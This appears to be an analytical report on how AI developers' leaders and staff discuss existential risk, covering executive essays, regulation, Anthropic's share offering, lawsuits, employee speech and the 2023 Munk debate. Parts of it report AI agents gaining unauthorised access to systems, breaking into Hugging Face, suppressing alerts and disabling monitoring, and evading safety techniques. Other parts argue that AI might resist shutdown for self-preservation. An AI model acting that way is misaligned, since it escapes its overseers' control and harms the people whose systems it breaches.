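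On 26 January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay warning about how AI "will test" humanity. He wrote it to jar people and provoke public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei set out the main argument for doom in some detail. According to this argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, does so in the real world, and ends up disempowering or destroying humanity. Amodei objected that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. He wrote that models in Anthropic's research pick up a range of humanlike personalities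 from their training text, rather than single-mindedly pursuing a narrow goal. But he accepted a weaker version of the worry. He agreed that models behave strangely, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that an intelligent, autonomous system that is hard to control could threaten everyone.

That concession put Amodei closer to his opponents than his tone implied. He described "doomerism" as a quasi-religious way of thinking and said that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", without naming any of them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a mostly friendly review, the blogger Zvi objected to "doomerism" as a slur. The complaint is fair. People who think doom is certain need a different answer from people like Aaron Scher, who think the risk is far too high to accept, and readers cannot tell which group Amodei was answering.

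Amodei also called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He made the usual argument that rivals would continue, and saw no way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states. He preferred to deny those states advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. A supporter of the October 2025 call for a prohibition would have asked whether governments could create a way to enforce a halt. Six months later, Amodei signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked governments to help build tools for slowing down.

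Amodei's view of regulation also changed. In January he favoured limited rules, and said that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By the middle of the year he thought at least some of that evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had upset assumptions about cybersecurity. He now wanted something like the US Federal Aviation Administration for AI. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release.

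This is the clearest case of a chief executive naming in advance what would change his mind and then changing it. But he judged for himself whether his condition had been met, and the model that met it was Anthropic's own. He also rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", writing that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised "substantial financial backing", without naming a sum. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps lobbying for that proposal once a rival or the White House objects.

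### Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was talking about extinction before most of the AI industry existed. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He and Demis Hassabis signed the May 2023 statement, and neither has changed his public position as sharply as Altman has.

Hassabis has also answered a critic by name. In October 2023 LeCun accused him, Altman and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. Within days, Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. LeCun could respond on social media, and the public could compare the two men's positions, but they were exchanging statements through the press, so neither could ask the other a follow-up question.

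DeepMind's researchers have engaged more closely with critics. Rohin Shah discussed AI risk with Connor Leahy in Conjecture's 2022 series. In April 2025 Shah, Legg and colleagues published a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, on how they hope to prevent misuse and misalignment. The paper gives critics specific assumptions to dispute, which interviews seldom do.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2023 that one downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The presenter's voice-over then applied the remark to disinformation and fake images. Viewers could not tell whether Pichai meant those problems or something much worse.

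In July 2026 Hassabis wrote his own long essay, and his colleague Anca Dragan signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg wanted less talk of extinction from the start. When he first met Elon Musk in 2014, he brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers to help persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers might think companies like his would do harm with AI. When an interviewer asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".

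LeCun argued the case in public for years and was far more open to rebuttal than any chief executive. He wrote on social media, where opponents could reply directly. In October 2023 he attacked the three chief executives in a reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping those who wanted to ban open AI research. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions "numerous debates" in the year after his public warning, many with "my friend Yann LeCun".

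In his essay, Bengio sorted the objections he had met over a long dispute and answered them in turn. They included the claims that human-level AI is impossible, that it is decades away, that it will be kind to us, and that companies will build only safe systems. He answered the claim that it is decades away, for example, by saying that nobody knows the date and that laws and treaties take years to prepare. Readers can take any of LeCun's arguments and look for Bengio's reply. But LeCun could not make promises on Meta's behalf, so the open debate did not commit the company to anything.

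Zuckerberg's statements became more careful. By 2024 he was saying that nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk, a narrower claim than calling the fear hysterical. In a July 2025 post on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that such systems would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. In July 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", although none of the company's leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

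### xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia

Musk warned about AI long before he founded xAI. In 2015 he joined researchers in calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, according to NDTV, and he signed the 2023 pause letter a few months before he announced xAI. In 2024 he estimated the risk to be about as high as Amodei had in 2023. Musk comments in short posts and interviews, and he has not explained at comparable length why his warnings are consistent with building the technology.

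Microsoft's leaders have disagreed with each other in public. Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". A few weeks earlier, his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. An interviewer could ask Nadella whether he thinks Scott is mistaken.

Nvidia mainly sells the chips that developers need. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work", because it only processes data. He said he had never worried about the technology. The comparison doesn't address the risk, because AI systems, unlike microwaves, are trained to carry out long tasks by themselves. In the same profile, Huang told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a rule that seems unnecessary if AI poses no danger.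 Like Hassabis and Amodei, he published a long essay in July 2026.

### Chief executives and voted debates

None of these essays, posts or interviews mentions a developer's chief executive debating a critic on a motion put to a vote. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies do not publish lists of their leaders' debates and a small event could easily go unreported.

The clearest example of a developer's researcher risking a public debate with an audience vote is Yann LeCun. In June 2023, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where the audience voted before and after.

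Legislative hearings are the closest chief executives have come to a public debate. When Altman testified in 2023 and 2025, he had to answer questions he had not chosen, but the questioners were politicians with a few minutes each.

### The record by developer

The table gives examples rather than a complete record, so a dash does not mean that a developer has never used the method.

| Developer | Long essay or post | Interview | Joint statement | Technical report | Reply to a named critic | Consultation | Silence |
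|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman 2015, 2024; company 2023, 2025 | Altman 2023, 2024 | May 2023, July 2026 | GPT-4 system card, 2023 | – | Grants, 2023 | Extinction absent from Altman's 2024 essay |
| Anthropic | Company 2023; Amodei 2024, 2026 | Amodei 2023, 2026 | May 2023, July 2026 | Claude 4 system card, 2025 | Amodei on LeCun, 2026 | Model rules, 2023 | Few public answers in 2023 |
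| Google DeepMind | Hassabis 2026 | Legg 2011 | May 2023, July 2026 | Safety paper, 2025 | Hassabis on LeCun, 2023 | – | – |
| Meta | Zuckerberg 2025 | Zuckerberg 2016 | July 2026 | – | LeCun to Tegmark, 2023 | – | No leader signed in May 2023 |
| xAI | – | Musk 2024 | Musk, March 2023, before xAI | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Nadella 2023 | Scott, May 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Huang 2026 | Huang 2023 | – | – | – | – | – |

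Altman became less outspoken about extinction in the second half of 2023. He gave his reassuring interview before the board tried to remove him, although people sometimes link the change to that attempt. The change followed the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which brought OpenAI customers, investors and attention from regulators at the same time. The timing alone cannot show which of these mattered, or whether he had just changed his mind.

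Amodei moved the other way. He emphasized AI's benefits in 2024, warned at length in January 2026, and asked for binding rules after Mythos Preview, which he cites as the reason. Meta's change is smaller and harder to date. Zuckerberg had softened his language before LeCun left, so LeCun's departure cannot fully explain the change. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman publicly agreed.

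## What moves developers to speak about risk, and what holds them back

Sam Altman talked less about extinction once OpenAI had customers and investors to reassure, but Dario Amodei talked more about it while Anthropic prepared a record share sale. Commercial pressure alone can't explain both changes. Developers have several reasons to warn the public, and one executive can act on all of them at once.

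### Why a developer would warn about its own product

Some executives seem to believe what they say. Altman and DeepMind's Shane Legg both called AI a threat to humanity before they had an AI product to sell. Amodei said in a 2025 interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares, is better evidence than an interview because a false statement in it can cost the company money. In it, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

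Anthropic's use of its computers fits that belief less well. About 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, so the figure doesn't prove bad faith. But Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25%, and a company that believed this would probably devote more of its computing power to safety.

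Warnings also help with hiring. Many safety researchers want an employer that takes the danger seriously, and OpenAI ended its 2023 Superalignment announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs. Most of Anthropic's fights with the White House improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to recruit, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. But people who join a company out of concern about AI may later leave for the same reason and say so in public.

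A developer that fears a race has another reason to speak about risk. Doing so could help bring in a law that binds its rivals too, which would solve the problem. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers he knows feel their firms are caught in such a race, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

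But a company can call for regulation and still oppose each specific rule. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, says that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI didn't address the audits in its answer, but said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. The company has also called for national rules that include independent assessments, so it may object more to separate state laws than to audits. Its lobbying on a national bill would be a good test of whether it does.

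Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that safety also helps sales because business customers want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This gives Anthropic a reason to talk about how careful it is, but much less reason to talk about extinction. In its prospectus, the company warned that models might resist shutdown or conceal information, which is unlikely to reassure a bank that is about to install them.

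Developers' desire for a good reputation with officials explains their warnings in 2023 better than their warnings in 2026. Altman's testimony in 2023 made him a partner in writing the rules. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about extinction, but a company that mainly wanted to please officials would have accepted the terms.

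The most cynical explanation is that developers warn about risk as advertising, since a product that frightens its maker sounds powerful. Critics often cite GPT-2. In 2019, when Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the largest version of the model for fear of propaganda and spam. It released that version about nine months later, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", as The Indian Express recounts. Withholding it could have been hype or an honest mistake. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, said he had spent eight years trying to convince people that cybersecurity matters and "Dario did it in one week". So a warning can create demand, at least for security products.

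The advertising theory explains claims about power well but claims about lost control badly. Saying that a model can find flaws in any software helps sell it, but admitting that "we do not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger wrote of Anthropic in September 2026, does not. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that models' misbehaviour gave ordinary investors every reason to question whether the company could keep growing.

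Anthropic does invite some suspicion. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of the company's Fable 5 model, fearing that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic had dismissed that concern, and a group of experts who sided with it argued that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting holes in code. The experts may have been right, but if a developer stresses danger at a launch and its allies play it down when regulators act, people will reasonably wonder which account to believe.

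### David Sacks's charge, and the replies

A licence or an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so established companies can gain from rules that seem to burden them. The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic rests on this argument. The best-known person to make the charge is David Sacks, a venture investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he made it in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had just published an essay calling AI a "real and mysterious creature" and admitting he was afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

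Amodei answered a week later, pointing out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

This is a good reply about start-ups, but a weaker one about companies just above the threshold, which would have to comply without Anthropic's income. It also doesn't address stricter rules that Anthropic might want later. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, wrote that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal.'" He supports independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities but opposes restrictions that let the leading labs control the frontier.

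In April 2026 Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic was very good at releasing products and at "scaring people", and accused it of repeatedly launching models alongside research on extreme misuse. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss the scenarios in Anthropic's research as invented, though it doesn't rule out that the research was partly marketing.

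In 2025 Sacks had treated the fear of AI as a tactic, but by September 2026 he was taking it at face value. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, and Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense to run an AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity". He said Amodei should explain how to make the technology safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable.

Together, the two complaints can imply that Amodei is either insincere or irresponsible. Amodei usually answers that if he stopped, a less careful rival would carry on. Sacks can't easily reject this answer, because he makes the same argument about China. In the same interview, he said "If you can't control it, then don't do it", but also "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." He would have to explain why competition is a good reason for a country to continue but not for a company.

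The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against Amodei's suggestion, in his September plan, that the US government might grant antitrust exemptions so that AI companies could agree on safety standards. Competitors who slowed down together would also save billions on training, so a cartel might make the same request. Amodei paired this proposal with a promise to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, which is a real safeguard if they are allowed to publish what they find. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

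### Telling sincerity from self-interest

A sincere executive and a cynical one can give the same speech, so the useful evidence lies elsewhere.

A developer gives the best evidence of sincerity when it accepts a loss that its rivals avoid. Anthropic did so when it refused the Pentagon's terms, because it lost government work and was labeled a national security risk as a result. Its claim to have delayed Mythos is weaker evidence. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding the model back from February to June, but outsiders can't check when the model was ready. In February 2026 the company also dropped its pledge to pause, which counts against its sincerity.

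Private records would help even more. If executives talk about the danger in board meetings and personal messages the same way they do on stage, they probably mean it. Emails in which marketing staff plan warnings around a product launch would support Sacks. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records.

A researcher could test his claim about timing without private records. They could list every public warning by a developer and compare the dates with those of launches, funding rounds, votes on legislation and security incidents. Warnings that cluster before launches would support the advertising theory, though a new model also gives a developer new dangers to report.

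It is also a good sign if a proposed rule would bind the company's own best model and leave the decision to someone else. Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block releases meets both conditions in theory. The proposal would be more persuasive if Anthropic kept supporting it after the government blocked one of its models.

A company's motives matter much more when people have to trust its word than when others can check the claim, such as a claim that a model broke into a real company.

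### Political money and subpoenas

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group opposes politicians who want strict state rules on AI and chose Bores as its first target. OpenAI says that Brockman gives his own money and that the company doesn't fund the group. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, and argued that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

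Both sides are entitled to spend money on politics. But an advertising campaign against a legislator doesn't address his argument about audits, and he can't question the donors in return. Anthropic's political spending has the same limits.

OpenAI's subpoenas are more direct evidence of how open it is to criticism. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, said that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case in support of Musk and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding it.

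Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but not why it wanted messages about a bill. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so. A small group that expects criticism to bring weeks of legal work may well stay quiet next time, although Calvin and others responded by speaking out.

### What stops developers from speaking

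People often attribute a developer's silence about risk to its lawyers, its partners or the White House. The evidence for these explanations varies a great deal.

| Restraint | Evidence that it stopped someone speaking |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement agreements | Documented: a former OpenAI employee said he signed one to keep his shares |
| Confidentiality | Documented dismissal at OpenAI, but the two sides dispute the reason |
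| Share-offering rules | Documented effect on wording; any silence about risk is inferred |
| Lawsuits | Inferred |
| Hostile officials | Documented retaliation, according to one court; any silence is inferred |
| Commercial partners | Inferred |

### The quiet period and Anthropic's listing

"Quiet period" is the popular name for the limits that the US Securities Act of 1933 puts on promoting a share offering. Before a company files its registration statement, it may not offer shares to the general public. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly, so an interview that stirs up interest in the company can count even if nobody mentions shares. After the filing, executives may pitch the shares in person, but they have to make most written offers through the prospectus. Lawyers usually advise caution until 25 days after trading starts. The company can still publish ordinary factual news about its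 business and a short notice of a planned offering.

If executives say too much before a share sale, regulators can delay it, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. But the law doesn't require silence. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the text to its prospectus and went ahead with the listing.

Separately, liability for misleading investors pushes companies to say more about risk. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false statement or an important omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies have for cautious forecasts does not cover a first share sale. Lawyers therefore tend to remove promises and add warnings. In a debate held during the offering, a chief executive would run a greater legal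 risk by saying "we will solve this" than by saying "we might fail".

The quiet period around its public offering did not stop Anthropic from discussing catastrophe. The company submitted a confidential draft filing on 1 June 2026. In its notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said that it had not set the number of shares or their price, and cited the rule that allowed the announcement. Amodei published his call for a slowdown that September, and Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk the same week. Altman also questioned Anthropic's safety on a New York stage the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, although OpenAI had submitted its own confidential draft in June.

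Anthropic was much more guarded about the offering itself. It declined to comment when Reuters obtained a draft prospectus in September. It also told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal, probably because it feared leaks, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

Before Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. They did use those terms, but they also kept the word "existential". Risk takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

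Some of Anthropic's disclosures would help a critic in a debate. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, although Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued goals of their own. Its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, so their alignment might become harder to measure. It warned that capabilities might advance faster than safety measures, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

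The length of the section is weak evidence of motives. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks. Once Hubinger had written publicly about extinction, leaving it out would have been risky as well, because an investor who lost money could have quoted him in court. The disclosures are still useful, since Anthropic can no longer call these dangers speculation by outsiders.

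Trading began on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk that could make Anthropic lose its position and revenue, while Amodei's essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Both descriptions can be true, and the law seems to have had more effect on where and in what tone Anthropic disclosed the delay than on whether it disclosed it.

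### Lawsuits

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender profits and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

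Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. His figure of 80 known incidents comes from what the company told his office and counts losses of control during testing, not confirmed attacks.

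Publishing less would not necessarily protect OpenAI. Bonta also complains of a lack of transparency, and Florida's attorney general, who sued in June, alleges that OpenAI concealed risks and suppressed internal warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). A company facing both suits can get into trouble for hiding a danger and for describing it. The safest course is probably to report incidents promptly and make fewer promises.

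OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Two days after Bonta filed the suit, Altman and Brockman appeared together at a public conference, where Brockman said OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reported. The suit had not stopped them from talking about the incident, though lawyers may have limited what they said.

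### Confidentiality, officials and partners

Every developer has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as unreleased models and unrepaired security flaws, but the same rules can also cover evidence of danger. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says that he had shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI disputes his account, but other employees could see that he had been dismissed, whoever is right.

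Officials can punish a company more severely than critics can. Anthropic told investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It said they could also lead to visa action against its staff, Rahman reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company did not identify any visa action that had already happened.

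The Pentagon dispute is better documented. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the national security designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Amodei kept speaking throughout. This is a guess, but an engineer who needs a visa to stay in the country might reasonably be more careful.

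Commercial partners can also influence what a developer says, though less visibly. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts. Its large customers now include Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic therefore has a reason to criticise xAI's safety record less, but there is no published evidence that it has done so for this reason. Amodei has criticised an investor's business. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

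### Employees

Employees see more of what happens inside AI companies than the public does, but they can lose more by speaking out than their chief executives can. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred staff from revealing its existence, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, said he had signed only to keep his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

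Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. That July, one of its founders acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to criticise the company's safety record.

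On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked developers not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe giving them.

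California's SB 53 has since barred developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or takes part in a debate.

Both employees and executives signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive or chief scientist has also signed, so the letter is better evidence of agreement than of courage. The staff who endorsed the October 2025 call for a prohibition took a bigger risk because none of their leaders had endorsed it.

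Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Hubinger then supported him while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Other colleagues also supported Coxon, and three days later Benton announced that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable" (translated from the Romanian report).

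Hubinger probably said what he thought in his post, and Anthropic let him, which is to its credit. Axios reported that many people took the post for either a blunder or a marketing trick before the share sale, but the marketing theory requires Anthropic to have wanted a senior employee to tell future shareholders that it had no plan for its central problem. Still, we can learn little from Hubinger's case about a junior engineer with most of her savings in the company's shares. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most of them must fix the price and date of each sale of their remaining shares in advance. Anthropic intends this rule partly to let executives share sensitive information more freely inside the company, which would leave employees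 knowing more that they may not repeat outside it.

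## Live debates, talks and interviews

The audience at a live talk, interview or debate hears each argument about AI risk at the speaker's pace and can't go back to check a step. These formats differ mostly in how soon someone who knows the subject can object.

| Form | Who sets the question | How long a claim can stand unanswered | Who may follow up | What audiences tend to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
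| Talk | The speaker | Until questions at the end, or for good | Usually nobody, since each listener gets one question | A clear story |
| Interview | The host | Until the host objects | The host | Ease and apparent candour |
| Formal debate | The organiser, through the motion | As long as an opening statement | The opponents, within their time | A quick, confident reply |
| Rotating challengers | The person in the middle | A few seconds | Each challenger, until the audience removes them | Pace |

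Even a well-prepared interviewer can miss an obvious objection. In June 2023 Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the Munk Debates in Toronto, interviewed four AI researchers one at a time before they debated each other. Yann LeCun told him that if bad actors had powerful AI, the good people would outnumber them and have better funding and more powerful AI. Griffiths answered "Fascinating stuff" and changed the subject, according to the transcript in The Hub (2023). Max Tegmark told him that many mass shooters, given a superintelligent AI, would tell it to kill as many people as possible. Griffiths didn't ask Tegmark whether defenders with their own AI could stop them.

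Griffiths pressed LeCun on the risks that scientists took in the Manhattan Project. But no one tested either guest's account of misuse, although the guests could have quickly tested each other's.

### Ten seconds to object, two minutes to answer

In the same interview LeCun said that if engineers can't make a superintelligent system safe, "we're just not going to build it". Bengio later answered a very similar claim in writing. He argued that profit and safety can conflict, as they did when drug companies sold thalidomide, and that developers facing great uncertainty can easily persuade themselves they will solve the problem in time. He added that a very capable system could find loopholes in its instructions, as lawyers do in statutes. His answer is roughly 500 words and takes more than three minutes to read aloud, compared with about five seconds for LeCun's claim.

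In a live debate, objections can take longer to answer than to raise. A speaker can raise six in a minute. If each takes two minutes to answer, the opponent needs twelve minutes but may have only three. The audience may then assume the opponent has conceded any objections left unanswered.

People who warn about AI can use the same advantage. In the debate, Tegmark kept asking his opponents what probability they put on the danger. The question takes three seconds to ask, but a sceptic who thinks such numbers mean very little has to explain why, and can sound evasive while doing so. The fairest defence is probably to answer the strongest objection fully and tell the audience which others will have to wait.

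### The case for the Munk motion

The debate was held on 22 June 2023 before a full house at Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Tegmark and Bengio argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements. The opposing side gained 4% in the audience vote, by Global Nerdy's count.

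Tegmark had told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A system might destroy us as a by-product of pursuing another goal, as Altman had warned in 2015. A person might deliberately use an obedient system to kill. Or people might lose out in competition, as companies that keep human workers and managers lose to companies that replace them with AI. The same would happen to armies and governments, until humans were no longer in control or needed.

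The competition argument is the most interesting of the three because it doesn't require a malicious system or person. It also requires the most steps. It assumes that AI will do nearly every job better than people, and that voters and governments won't stop the process.

Bengio put misuse first. He argued that once many people can get hold of machines smarter than us, somebody will almost certainly give them instructions that lead to a catastrophe, whether out of malice or misunderstanding. He also argued that a machine might try to preserve itself, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it survives, and that this could lead it to try to control its surroundings, including the people who could switch it off.

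He said that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and that current systems lacked the human ability to deliberate before acting. Researchers might find what was missing in a few years or in several decades, but he thought work on the danger should begin immediately in either case.

### The case against it

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that demanding a solution in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He thought that human-level AI would not emerge suddenly and that engineers would have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could run in isolation and switch off.

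He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He said humans and baboons have that desire because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans don't have it, and engineers can leave it out of a machine. This rebuts the films in which robots resent their masters, but not Bengio's argument, in which a system seeks control because control is useful for some other goal, much as an orangutan with no interest in ruling anyone will still resist being killed.

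LeCun told Griffiths that the chatbots of the time were "intrinsically unsafe" and that scaling them up to human level would produce unsafe systems, a concession that would have been very useful to his opponents. He was calm because he expected better designs to replace them within five years and had a possible solution of his own. He said nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said that he had a solution and therefore wasn't worried.

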